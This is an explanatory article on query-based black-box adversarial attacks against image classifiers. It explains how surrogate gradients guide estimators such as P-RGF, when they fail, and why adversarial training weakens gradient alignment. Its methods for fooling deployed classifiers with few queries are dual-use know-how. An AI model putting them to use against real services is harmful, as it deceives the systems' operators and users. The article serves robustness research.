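# Why surrogate gradients fail to guide black-box attacks on adversarially trained and architecturally different image classifiers

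## How a substitute model's gradient guides a query-based attack

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. For example, an image classifier, a program that assigns a label to a picture, labels the original photograph a panda and the altered copy something else, although a person cannot tell the two apart. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the name and reported that images made to fool one network often fool another.

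Attackers who can look inside a model can easily find adversarial images. In a black-box attack, they cannot look inside the target model, but they can send it images and study the scores it returns. They can also examine a surrogate model, a different classifier of their own, and hope that it behaves like the target. Many attacks combine the two methods. The surrogate reduces the number of queries needed only to the extent that it resembles the target, and it resembles the target less when the target has a different architecture (arrangement of layers) or was trained to resist attack.

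### The slope that the attacker cannot see

A classifier receives an image as a list of D numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The attacker chooses a loss function f, which is high when the classifier does badly on the true label. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. The attacker then searches for the image with the highest loss within a fixed distance of the original. This distance, ε, is called the perturbation budget.

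The input gradient, ∇f(x), makes the search easy. It is a list of D numbers, one for each colour value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Together, these numbers point in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, takes a small step in that direction, moves the image back inside the budget if the step has left it, and repeats. The name comes from minimisation, but here the method increases the loss. Anyone with the model's parameters can compute the gradient exactly.

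Commercial services usually keep their models' parameters private. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) defines black-box access as the ability to submit any image and see the probability of every class, but not to calculate the gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes the score-based setting similarly and adds a query budget, which limits the number of images the attacker may send. (Some services return only a label. Attacks on those are called "decision-based" and are generally harder.) The attacker can use the scores to calculate the loss at any image, but they don't know in which direction the loss increases.

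The obvious way to estimate the gradient is to raise one colour value by a tiny amount, query the classifier, measure how much the loss changed, and repeat for every other value. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, calculate how many queries this takes for Inception-v3, a well-known classifier whose input has 268,203 numbers. One gradient takes 268,204 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. They quote a price of 2.40 dollars per thousand queries at one image-checking service of the time, so a single gradient would cost about 640 dollars.

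### Estimating the gradient from random directions

The random gradient-free (RGF) estimate gives up on measuring every number and settles for a rough answer. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, set it out in a form that amounts to five steps:

1. Draw a random direction u, a list of D numbers scaled to have length 1.
2. Query the target at the current image x and at x + σu, where σ is a small number, and compute the loss at both.
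3. Take the difference and divide by σ. The result, (f(x + σu) − f(x)) / σ, is approximately the slope of the loss along u.
4. Multiply u by that slope.
5. Do the same for q directions and average the results.

An example with an "image" of only two numbers shows why this works. Suppose the true gradient, which the attacker does not know, is (3, 4). The first direction drawn is (1, 0). The loss rises along it at a rate of 3, so it contributes (3, 0). The second is (0.6, −0.8), along which the loss falls at a rate of 1.4. Multiplying this direction by −1.4 reverses it, so the draw pointed downhill but its contribution, (−0.84, 1.12), points uphill. The average of the two contributions is (1.08, 0.56), which points up and to the right, as the true gradient does, but too far to the right.

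The loss at x is the same for every direction, so the attacker queries it once and then needs one new query per direction. Natural evolution strategies (NES), a closely related method, queries on both sides of the image, at x + σu and x − σu, so it needs two per direction. Javeri and colleagues say the one-sided formula is still widely used.

PGD normally rescales the gradient before each step, so only the direction of an estimate matters. The natural measure of its quality is therefore cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This equals the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. The estimate (1.08, 0.56) has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the true gradient (3, 4). The direction (4, 3) would have scored 0.96, while the perpendicular direction (4, −3) scores 0 and the opposite direction (−3, −4) scores −1.

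*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) shows that the cosine also determines how much a small step raises the loss. If the step is so small that the loss is effectively linear, moving a distance ε along the true gradient raises the loss by ε times the gradient's length. Moving the same distance in another direction raises it by that amount multiplied by the cosine. In the example, a step along (1, 0) raises the loss by 3ε and the best possible step raises it by 5ε, so the ratio is 0.6, the cosine. The derivation is exact only for Euclidean distance, but similar reasoning applies to other measures.

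Real images have far more than two dimensions, so estimating the gradient takes many queries. In a space of D dimensions, the squared cosines between the gradient and any D mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so the expected squared cosine for a random direction is 1/D. For Inception-v3, the typical cosine is about 0.002. Nearly every random direction is therefore nearly perpendicular to the gradient, and a query along it reveals almost nothing. Averaging the estimates from q random directions raises the squared cosine to about q/D, as long as q is much smaller than D. Fifty queries give a cosine of about 0.014, and an image with four times as many pixels needs four times as many queries for an estimate of the same quality.

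An attack can succeed with a poor gradient estimate, since many small steps in a slightly uphill direction still increase the loss. Ilyas and colleagues proved in *Prior Convictions* that estimators like NES, which use random directions, are already close to the best possible for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient. A much better estimate requires such knowledge, and they suggested two kinds. The gradient changes little from one step of the attack to the next, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar entries in it. A surrogate offers a third kind of prior knowledge.

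### The surrogate as a promising direction

An attacker can train or download a surrogate, a classifier for the same task as the target, and compute its input gradient without querying the target. The simplest way to use this gradient is a pure transfer attack, in which the attacker makes an adversarial example on the surrogate and submits the finished image to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines this setting as one where the attacker issues no queries to the target while making the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave an early reason to expect such attacks to succeed. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, they argued that networks are vulnerable because they respond to their inputs in a largely linear way, and that this also explains why the same adversarial image fools networks with different architectures and training data.

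Cheng and colleagues point out that a pure transfer attack cannot correct itself. If following the surrogate's gradient doesn't fool the target, the attacker finds out only at the end. A query-based attack corrects itself constantly, but it needs thousands of queries that each provide almost no information.

It therefore makes sense to combine the surrogate's gradient with queries to the target. Let v be that gradient, scaled to length 1. The attacker has more reason to try v than a random direction. They can query the target at x + σv, or they can tilt random directions towards v and query along those, as Cheng and colleagues' P-RGF method does. Either way, the attacker uses the target's scores to test the surrogate's information. Information used in this way is called a transfer prior, and the prior weight, λ, sets how heavily the attack relies on it.

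How much the surrogate helps now depends on the gradient alignment, α, which is the cosine between its gradient and the target's at the same image. Even a small α can be useful. On Inception-v3, a surrogate with an α of 0.05 looks almost unrelated to the target, yet its gradient is about 25 times better aligned than a typical random direction. A negative α matters little if the attack checks the sign. One query along v shows whether the loss rises or falls, and if it falls, the attacker uses −v instead. With this check, a surrogate gradient that points exactly opposite to the target's is as useful as a perfectly aligned one, and only a perpendicular gradient is useless.

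The attacker does not know α. Random directions all come from the same distribution, so their cosines with the true gradient are similar and easy to predict. Surrogates differ from one another, which makes their cosines less predictable. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), which studies label-only attacks, gives this as its reason for measuring each surrogate's direction more precisely than the random ones.

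*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, puts attacks that combine a substitute model with queries in a separate "combination" category. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes a growing body of work that uses prior knowledge from surrogates or image-generating models to reduce the number of queries.

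### Training a classifier to resist

Most classifiers learn from ordinary images. Such a classifier is a standard model. Adversarial training produces a robust model instead, by attacking the classifier throughout its training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual form, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

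min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, x for a training image, y for its true label, δ for a change within the perturbation budget and L for the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the δ that most increases the current classifier's loss. In practice, PGD carries out this search. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images instead of the originals. For each batch of images, the procedure runs a few steps of PGD, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the results. The attack then starts again on the next batch, against a slightly more robust classifier.

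A later variant, TRADES, turns up in many of the experiments on surrogates. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the objective in two. If M(x) is the classifier's output for image x, TRADES minimises the average of

L(M(x), y) + β · max over allowed x′ of L(M(x), M(x′))

The left-hand term penalizes wrong answers on the clean image. The right-hand term penalizes the classifier if its output on any nearby image x′ differs from its output on the clean image, whether or not the clean output is correct. In the formula of Mądry and colleagues, the attack aims to push the output away from the true label, while in TRADES it aims to push it away from the classifier's own output on the clean image. At the clean image itself, the difference between the two outputs and its gradient are both zero, so the procedure adds a little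 random noise to give PGD a nonzero gradient to follow. A larger weight β, which the paper writes as 1/λ and which is unrelated to the prior weight of an attack, makes the classifier more robust but less accurate on clean images.

Both methods change how the loss responds to small changes in the image, which is what the input gradient describes. A standard surrogate may therefore be a poor guide to a robust target, even if the two models assign the same label to nearly every ordinary photograph.

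### How papers score an attack

Three quantities recur in the experiments, and each has its own trap.

The meaning of the perturbation budget ε depends on its norm, the rule for measuring the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to each colour value. If values range from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.05 lets each one move by about 13 of the usual 255 steps. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attack may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

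The attack success rate is the share of test images that the attack causes the classifier to misclassify within the perturbation budget and, if there is one, the query budget. It is normally computed only over images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, warns that papers enforce different limits, and that a high rate under loose limits may be less impressive than a lower one under strict limits. Even the survey lists P-RGF as having no query limit, although Cheng and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it finishes within 10,000 queries.

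The query count is usually a mean or median over successful attacks only, which can make the better attack look worse. For example, suppose two attacks are run on 100 images with a cap of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A fools the classifier on 60 images at 500 queries each and fails on the rest. Attack B matches A on those 60 and also succeeds on 35 harder images at 3,000 queries each. Over successes, A averages 500 queries and B about 1,420, though B is never slower on any image and fails far less often. If every failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages become 4,300 for A and 1,850 for B. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) leaves failures out of its main results but counts them in a similar way in an appendix. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues address the problem differently, by also comparing attacks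 on the images where the baseline attack succeeded.

Reporting the success rate alongside query counts is especially important when a surrogate guides the attack. The surrogate may speed up the attack on easy images but make it fail on some hard ones, so the mean query count can drop even though the attack succeeds on fewer images.

### When the guide becomes a burden

An attack that tests the surrogate's direction v, or measures its alignment α with the true gradient, has fewer queries left for random directions. A sampled direction that contains a large share of v also has a smaller component in other directions. If v is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, the attacker would have learned more without it. The break-even alignment is the value of α above which using the surrogate works better than using the same number of queries without it.

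Below that value, the outcome depends on the attack. An attack that measures α and lowers λ in time may lose only a few queries, while one with a fixed λ keeps following the surrogate however poor its guidance is. Attacks such as P-BO, which use the surrogate's whole loss function rather than just its gradient, can also fail in other ways. Whether the surrogate's direction helps, makes no difference or does harm depends on how large α must be for it to help, and on how large α is between real classifiers that differ in training or architecture.

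## How much gradient agreement a guide needs

Suppose an attacker can use 50 queries for each estimate of the target's gradient, and has a surrogate whose gradient has alignment α with it, where α is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The surrogate becomes worth using at a value of α close to 0. For an image of the size that Inception-v3 takes, this break-even value is about 0.014, which corresponds to an angle of 89.2 degrees. For the much smaller images of CIFAR-10, a popular test set, it is about 0.13. Both figures follow from Cheng and colleagues' analysis of their P-RGF attack. The same analysis shows that an attack that relies too heavily on a poor surrogate can waste more than nine tenths of its queries.

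### Tilting the random directions

P-RGF differs from the plain RGF estimate only in how it draws its directions. Each one is

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r

As before, v is the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1, and r is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to v. To get r, the attacker draws a random direction, subtracts its component along v and rescales the result. The rest of the procedure is unchanged.

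The prior weight λ is the share of u's squared length that lies along v. At λ = 1, u equals v; at λ = 0.5, it lies at 45 degrees to v; and at λ = 0, it is perpendicular to v. A uniformly random direction in D dimensions has, on average, 1/D of its squared length along any given line, so λ = 1/D corresponds to having no guide.

### Scoring an estimate

Cheng and colleagues compare values of λ by calculating the average error between the estimate and the true gradient. Because only the estimate's direction matters, they first scale it by the constant that minimizes this error. From the error they derive a quality function F(λ), the share of the gradient's squared length that the estimate recovers. It ranges from 0 to 1, and its square root is close to the expected cosine between the estimate and the gradient.

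The formula is easier to read in two pieces. If the true gradient has length 1, let

a = λα² + (1 − λ)(1 − α²)/(D − 1)

b = λ²α² + (1 − λ)²(1 − α²)/(D − 1)²

The first, a, is the average uphill part of the estimate, meaning its component along the true gradient. The second, b, is the squared length that the estimate would have after endless queries, when all the randomness had averaged out. Then

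F(λ) = a² / [(1 − 1/q)·b + a/q]

The denominator is the average squared length of an estimate made from q directions. F is therefore the squared uphill part divided by the squared length, as in a squared cosine.

The cosine is squared because the progress an attacker can count on in one step is proportional to its square, as *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows. Along a direction with slope s, a step of length η changes the loss by at least sη − ½Lη², where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. The best step length is s/L, which guarantees a gain of at least s²/(2L). A steeper direction helps twice, because the loss rises faster along it and the attacker can safely take a longer step. This single-step result doesn't require the loss to be convex (bowl-shaped), although the paper's results on overall convergence speed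 do.

A PGD attack usually takes steps of a fixed length, so the gain grows with the cosine itself. F still ranks estimates correctly, but it exaggerates the differences between them.

### The break-even alignment

Two values of λ settle the basic comparison. An attacker who follows the surrogate alone has λ = 1, and the formula reduces to F = α². An attacker who ignores the surrogate has λ = 1/D, and it reduces to F = q/(D + q − 1). The surrogate alone is better when

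α² > q/(D + q − 1)

Inception-v3 takes photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, at 299 by 299 pixels, so D = 268,203. With q = 50, the right-hand side is 50/268,252, or about 0.000186, and its square root, the break-even alignment, is 0.0137. Many other ImageNet classifiers take images at 224 by 224 pixels, which raises the break-even alignment to 0.018. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, so D = 3,072. The right-hand side is then 50/3,121, or about 0.016, and the break-even alignment is 0.127.

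Rearranging the inequality gives the number of unguided queries that a surrogate is worth, α²(D − 1)/(1 − α²). At an alignment of 0.05, a surrogate is worth about 670 queries per gradient estimate on Inception-v3 but fewer than 8 on CIFAR-10, because random directions are much worse guides in Inception-v3's larger input space. On large inputs, even a cosine this small can therefore save an attacker hundreds of queries at every step.

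The comparison slightly understates the surrogate's value, because its gradient requires no queries. It also overstates that value, because an attacker without a surrogate need not search all 268,203 dimensions. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries, so the attacker can draw random patterns on a coarse grid of 50 by 50 cells and enlarge them. Cheng and colleagues do this in one version of their attack, which leaves d = 7,500 dimensions to search. The quality of the unguided estimate becomes A²q/(d + q − 1), where A² is the share of the gradient's squared length that the coarse patterns can express. Whether a surrogate helps therefore depends partly on how efficient the unguided attack is. If A² is a quarter, the break-even alignment for 50 queries rises from 0.014 to 0.041, and if the coarse patterns could express the whole gradient, it would be 0.081.

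Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2018) independently reached a similar answer in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, without adversarial examples in mind. They wanted to minimise functions whose true gradient is unavailable but has a biased substitute. Their method also stretches the random search towards the substitute, and they worked out the best amount of stretching for an estimate made from one pair of queries. With a single guiding direction in n dimensions, the attacker should ignore the guide if its cosine with the true gradient is below √(1/n) and rely on it completely above √(5/(n + 4)). For an image of Inception-v3's size, these thresholds are 0.0019 and 0.0043, so the attacker should combine the guide with random search only in a narrow range. The formula of Cheng and colleagues also gives a break-even alignment of 0.0019 when q = 1.

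An attack can fail even when the surrogate passes the break-even point. Ilyas and colleagues tested how accurate a gradient must be to fool Inception-v3 in a single step, using only the sign of each gradient entry and a budget of 0.05 under the ℓ∞ norm. They set a randomly chosen 20% of the signs correctly and the rest at random, and the classifier still mislabelled more than 60% of the images. Such a pattern has a cosine of about 0.2 with the correct one. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.014 falls far short of that, as does an estimate from 50 random queries. Reaching a cosine of 0.2 with the gradient through random queries alone would take about 11,000 queries. Below that level, the attacker has to rely on many small steps, and the break-even point only indicates whether the surrogate or random queries give a more useful direction for each step.

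### How a fixed weight wastes queries

An attacker who knows α can use Cheng and colleagues' formula to find the λ that maximises F. Without knowing α, an attacker might fix λ at a compromise value such as 0.5.

Suppose the surrogate turns out to be no better than a random direction, so that α² = 1/D. The quantity a is then exactly 1/D whatever the value of λ, and the formula simplifies to

F ≈ (1/D) · q/[(q − 1)λ² + 1]

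With λ = 0.5 and q = 50, the fraction is 50/13.25, or about 3.8. Without the surrogate, F would have been about 50/D. The attacker has used 50 queries to get an estimate that four random ones could have matched.

More queries don't fix this, because the fraction approaches 1/λ² as q grows. For λ = 0.5 that limit is 4, so even a thousand guided queries are less useful than four unguided ones.

This happens because every query includes the surrogate's direction, v. In an unguided estimate, each query contributes a very small uphill part and a much larger sideways part. The sideways parts point in 50 different directions and mostly cancel when the attacker averages them, while the uphill parts add up. In a guided estimate, every query direction leans towards v, so the slope along each one includes the same small amount, √λ·α, due to v. Each of the 50 queries therefore adds the same small push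 along v, and these pushes add up just as the uphill parts do, even though v is almost entirely sideways.

At chance-level alignment, the guided and unguided estimates contain equal amounts of the true gradient, but the guided one is 3.6 times as long, and the extra length lies along v. When PGD rescales the estimate, the useful part shrinks by the same factor, and the expected cosine falls from 0.0137 to 0.0038. *Adaptively Incorporating Directional Hints into Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) describes the same distortion in the method of Maheswaranathan and colleagues. With a single guide, stretched sampling amplifies the gradient's component along the guide by a factor of order D relative to its other components. In P-RGF with λ = 0.5, the factor is exactly D − 1, or 268,202 for Inception-v3.

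The table shows how many unguided queries it would take to match the quality of each of four estimates for an image of that size. The surrogate-only estimate uses no queries, and the other three use 50 each.

| Alignment α | Surrogate alone | P-RGF, λ = 0.5 | P-RGF, λ = 0.05 | One query along v, 49 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 48 | 49 |
| 0.0019 (chance) | 1 | 3.8 | 45 | 50 |
| 0.005 | 7 | 9 | 39 | 56 |
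| 0.01 | 27 | 28 | 47 | 76 |
| 0.02 | 107 | 107 | 102 | 156 |
| 0.05 | 670 | 660 | 510 | 720 |

With λ = 0.5, the guided attack starts to outperform the unguided one at an alignment of about 0.0135, almost the same as the break-even point for the surrogate alone. Above that, it barely improves on the surrogate alone despite using 50 more queries, because at this weight the estimate is mostly v and the attacker is in effect following the surrogate. In experiments on three standard classifiers, Cheng and colleagues found that P-RGF with λ = 0.5 succeeded slightly less often than the attack with no surrogate.

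A lower fixed weight is a much better choice. With λ = 0.05, a useless surrogate wastes about a tenth of the attacker's queries at chance level and about a fifth at the worst point in the table, while a good surrogate still provides most of its benefit.

In the top row, a surrogate exactly perpendicular to the gradient does less damage at λ = 0.5 than one at chance level, because the fixed amount in each slope is zero and the pushes along v take random signs and cancel. The attacker loses only the half of each direction spent on v. This helps little in practice, since a surrogate unrelated to the target typically has a cosine of around 0.002, either positive or negative.

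The damage also depends on how many queries the attacker averages. If q = 1, the formula gives F = 1/D for a chance-level surrogate at any weight, the same as with no guide, because the damage accumulates only when several queries are averaged. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a fixed half-and-half weighting in all their experiments and reported that it worked well. It may have worked well partly because they made each estimate from a single pair of queries.

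### Giving the surrogate a query of its own

The last column of the table shows that the loss is avoidable. Cheng, Wu and Zhu analyse an estimator that they call PRGF, without the hyphen, which queries once along v and then along random directions perpendicular to v and to one another. It multiplies each direction by its measured slope and adds the results. If the slope along v is close to zero, v contributes next to nothing. With q random directions in addition to v, the expected squared cosine is

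α² + q(1 − α²)/(D − 1)

A useless surrogate therefore wastes one of the attacker's 50 queries. For an equal total number of queries, the surrogate breaks even at exactly α² = 1/D, the chance level, which gives α = 0.0019 for Inception-v3. This is lower than 0.014 because the surrogate has to beat only the one random direction it replaces. In general, the break-even alignment is roughly √(n/D), where n is the number of random queries the attacker gives up to use the surrogate.

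Cheng and colleagues also tested a method that makes an ordinary unguided estimate, scales it to length 1 and takes a weighted average with v. With equal weights and a chance-level surrogate, the result is worth about 33 unguided queries, compared with 3.8 for P-RGF at λ = 0.5. The same nominal weight of one half can mean very different degrees of trust in different attacks, because the averaging method adds v only once, after the random parts have already cancelled.

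Label-only attacks have a similar threshold. The attacker searches for the direction in which the distance to a misclassified image is shortest, and α measures how well the surrogate predicts the gradient of that distance. According to *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, a single surrogate improves the gradient estimate once α² exceeds about 2/(πD), which on CIFAR-10 means an α of about 0.014.

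The same paper includes a case where a fixed weight fails in the opposite way. Its lower-query estimator records only whether the objective rises or falls along each direction, so the surrogate gets the same weight as each random direction. With 200 directions on CIFAR-10, this beats the unguided version for alignments between 0.014 and 0.611 but does worse above that range. A perfect surrogate would give an expected cosine of 0.07, against about 0.20 with no surrogate, because the other 199 directions would be perpendicular to the gradient and the estimator would still add them at full weight.

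### Why a reversed guide is harmless

The formula for F contains α only as α², so P-RGF works equally well with a reversed surrogate and needs no separate sign check. It multiplies each direction by the slope along it, so a downhill direction gets a negative multiplier and is reversed. The uphill part of each contribution is the square of a slope, which cannot be negative. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call the resulting distortion "safe" bias, because the average estimate may be far from the true gradient but never points downhill. Such an estimate can still be nearly worthless, as the 3.8 in the table shows.

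Plain averaging lacks this protection. Suppose α is −0.0137 and the attacker gives equal weight to v and to an estimate from 50 random queries, whose expected cosine is +0.0137. Their components along the gradient cancel, so the combined direction is on average perpendicular to the gradient. Plain averaging therefore needs the one-query sign check.

The attacker has to repeat the check as the attack moves, because the sign can differ from one image to the next. For the same reason, the average of α², or of its absolute value, is more informative than the average of α. If a surrogate had an α of 0.1 on half the test images and −0.1 on the other half, its mean alignment would be zero, yet it would be as useful as about 2,700 queries per estimate on every image of Inception-v3's input size.

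When a surrogate fails, its gradient is most likely nearly perpendicular to the target's, so reversing its sign would not help. The surrogate's gradient could point consistently away from the target's only if both models responded to the same image features. If the surrogate responds to different features, its gradient will be nearly perpendicular to the target's, as a random direction would be.

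### What the formulas assume

The formula for F is exact only when the loss is linear around the image, or in the limit as the probing distance σ shrinks to zero. Cheng, Wu and Zhu assume in their analysis that each query returns an exact slope, and they list this as a limitation. *Adaptively Incorporating Directional Hints into Zeroth-Order Optimization* points out that a real attacker sees only function values.

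For a smooth loss, the error in a measured slope is at most ½Lσ, so a smaller step σ makes the slope more accurate. Ilyas and colleagues warn that a smaller step also makes the measurement less reliable, because the difference between the two scores eventually becomes too small to distinguish from rounding and noise. Cheng and colleagues set σ to 0.0001·√D, or about 0.05 for Inception-v3. Spread over the whole image, this changes a typical colour value by 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores colours in steps of 0.004, so a service that accepted only such files would lose the change to rounding. Querying on both sides of the image, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues do, cancels the error from simple curvature but doubles the number of queries.

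Errors of this kind affect random directions more than surrogate gradients. The slope along a random direction is typically 0.002 times the length of the gradient, while the slope along a surrogate with an alignment of 0.014 is seven times larger and so easier to distinguish from noise. Computing the surrogate's own gradient takes no queries, so noise in the scores can affect only the choice of sign. This noise therefore lowers the alignment a surrogate needs to be worth following. The sign check becomes unreliable only when the slope along v is too small to distinguish from the noise, and a surrogate that poor would help little in either direction.

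Linearity must also hold over the step that follows the estimate, which is much longer than the probe. In the ℓ2 experiments of Cheng and colleagues, each step had length 2, about 39 times the probing distance, within a total budget of 16.4. If the target's gradient changes direction sharply over that distance, even a perfect estimate at the starting point can send the attack in the wrong direction.

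## What adversarial training does to gradient agreement

The gradients of a standard surrogate and an adversarially trained target are about as closely aligned as two random directions. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports mean cosines of 0.005 and 0.012 for two such pairs on CIFAR-10. For images of that size, the cosine between a random direction and the target's gradient is typically 0.018 in magnitude, and a surrogate needs a cosine of 0.127 to match 50 unguided queries. Pairs of robust models have much higher cosines, from 0.21 to 0.49.

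### Measured cosines

Wang, Chang and colleagues' defence adds a small protective change to a photograph before its owner publishes it. The method needs a surrogate whose gradients resemble those of classifiers the owner has never seen. They compared five candidate surrogates with one robust target, XCiT-L12, in experiments with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Surrogate | Training | Mean cosine with the robust target | Unguided queries it is worth |
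|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | standard | 0.0052 | 0.08 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | standard | 0.0124 | 0.5 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | robust | 0.2093 | 140 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | robust | 0.4838 | 940 |
| PreActResNet-18 | robust | 0.4904 | 970 |

The last column applies the formula α²(D − 1)/(1 − α²), assuming that every image has the mean cosine. Under that assumption, each of the two standard surrogates is worth less than one random query. The two versions of WideResNet-28-10 have the same architecture, so the rise in mean cosine from 0.012 to 0.209 must come from their training.

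The paper reports that the losses in the same table come from 100 images, but it gives no separate count for the cosines. The mean cosines are also signed, so positive and negative values could cancel and make a useful surrogate look worthless. Such cancellation is unlikely here, because a pure transfer attack would then succeed on many of the images with a positive cosine, and in the ImageNet experiments below it succeeds on almost none.

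The published evidence for ImageNet is less exact. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) computes the cosine for every pair of surrogate and target in the study, averaged over 1,000 images. It plots the results as a matrix, and the text gives only the ordering, with robust targets aligning better with robust surrogates than with standard ones, even when the robust surrogate has a very different architecture and size.

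Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, adversarially trained surrogates with increasing perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. They then measured the cosine similarity between each surrogate's gradients and those of standard targets. The similarity fell steadily as the training budget grew. Because cosine similarity is symmetric, this result applies equally to a standard surrogate and a robust target. Within each curve of similarity against budget, only the budget and the random seed change, so the decline is harder to attribute to an accidental difference between models than it would be in a comparison of two downloaded ones.

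The gradients of two standard models do not agree closely either. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an average cosine between the surrogates and the black-box targets of 0.024 for an ordinary momentum attack and 0.032 for its own method. Because these are averages over whole sets of models, they indicate only the order of magnitude. Still, on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a cosine of 0.024 is as useful as about 87 unguided queries per gradient estimate. Adversarial training can therefore make a surrogate useless by removing only this slight agreement.

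In the most recent comparison, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a standard and a robust version of each of four architectures. They replaced the gradient for each colour value with its sign, +1 or −1, or with 0 if it was smaller than 0.00001 in size, and then took the cosine between the resulting maps over 100 images. The cosine was near zero for every pair that included a standard model and positive for every pair of robust ones. Because all nonzero gradients count equally in this measure, it could miss agreement concentrated in a few large entries. This may be why it finds almost no agreement between standard models, which often do share adversarial examples.

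### Different features

The usual explanation is that standard and adversarially trained models rely on different features of the image. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) illustrates this with an artificial task simple enough to work through by hand.

Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of, say, 10,000 weak features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.03 towards the label. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01 and leaves the shift at 0.03, so a classifier that uses the average is right more than 99% of the time. Ordinary training favours this classifier because the strong feature alone is right only 95% of the time.

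An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move each weak feature's shift from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the accurate classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. Adversarial training therefore favours a classifier that uses only the strong feature, even though this limits its accuracy to 95%.

Both classifiers are linear, so their input gradients are proportional to their weights. The standard classifier's gradient lies entirely along the weak features, and the robust classifier's entirely along the strong one. The cosine similarity between the two gradients is therefore zero, even though the classifiers agree on about 95% of inputs. An attacker who follows the standard classifier's gradient makes large changes to features that have no effect on the robust classifier.

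Real images could contain weak features of this kind. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) slightly altered training images so that a standard classifier classified each one as some other class, then labelled each image with that wrong class. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, yet a new classifier trained on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help identify the classes but that people do not notice. The paper calls these non-robust features. Two standard models can learn the same ones, which would explain why they share adversarial examples. Adversarial training penalises reliance on these features.

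The measured cosines fit this account. The cosine between standard and robust models is near zero and falls as adversarial training gets stronger, while the cosine between robust models is much higher. Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain this decline differently. They suggest that adversarial images lie outside the distribution of natural photographs, and that a model's gradients agree less with those of standard models whenever its training data shifts. In support, they tested four common training techniques that alter the images or labels without any attack, such as blending two photographs or cutting out a patch. All four lowered the cosine with standard targets, and stronger versions generally lowered it more.

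So a fall in alignment does not by itself show that a model has stopped using non-robust features. Under both accounts, the gradients of two robust models should also align with each other, because the models share both features and altered training data. The appearance of the gradients favours the features account.

### Gradients that follow edges

Displayed as an image, a standard model's input gradient looks like noise, while a robust model's loosely resembles the photograph, as *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) illustrates on CIFAR-10. Wang, Chang and colleagues show the same contrast in the changes their method makes to a picture of a car. The changes computed on different robust models all have the shape of the car, but those computed on standard models have no visible structure.

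This suggests why robust models' gradients agree even when their architectures differ. If two networks' gradients both follow the outline of the car in the photograph, they will be similar. Nothing visible in the photograph makes a standard model's gradient similar to another model's.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tested whether edge-following gradients are enough to make a model robust. It describes three attempts to train a classifier on natural images while pushing its gradients to match a map of the edges:

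- Matching the gradient of the loss to the edge map failed, because the training did not converge.
- Matching only the size of the gradient at each pixel, and ignoring its sign, did converge, but the classifier was not robust.
- Matching the signed gradient of the correct class's score worked. The classifier reached about 60% of the robustness of the best adversarial training against AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks.

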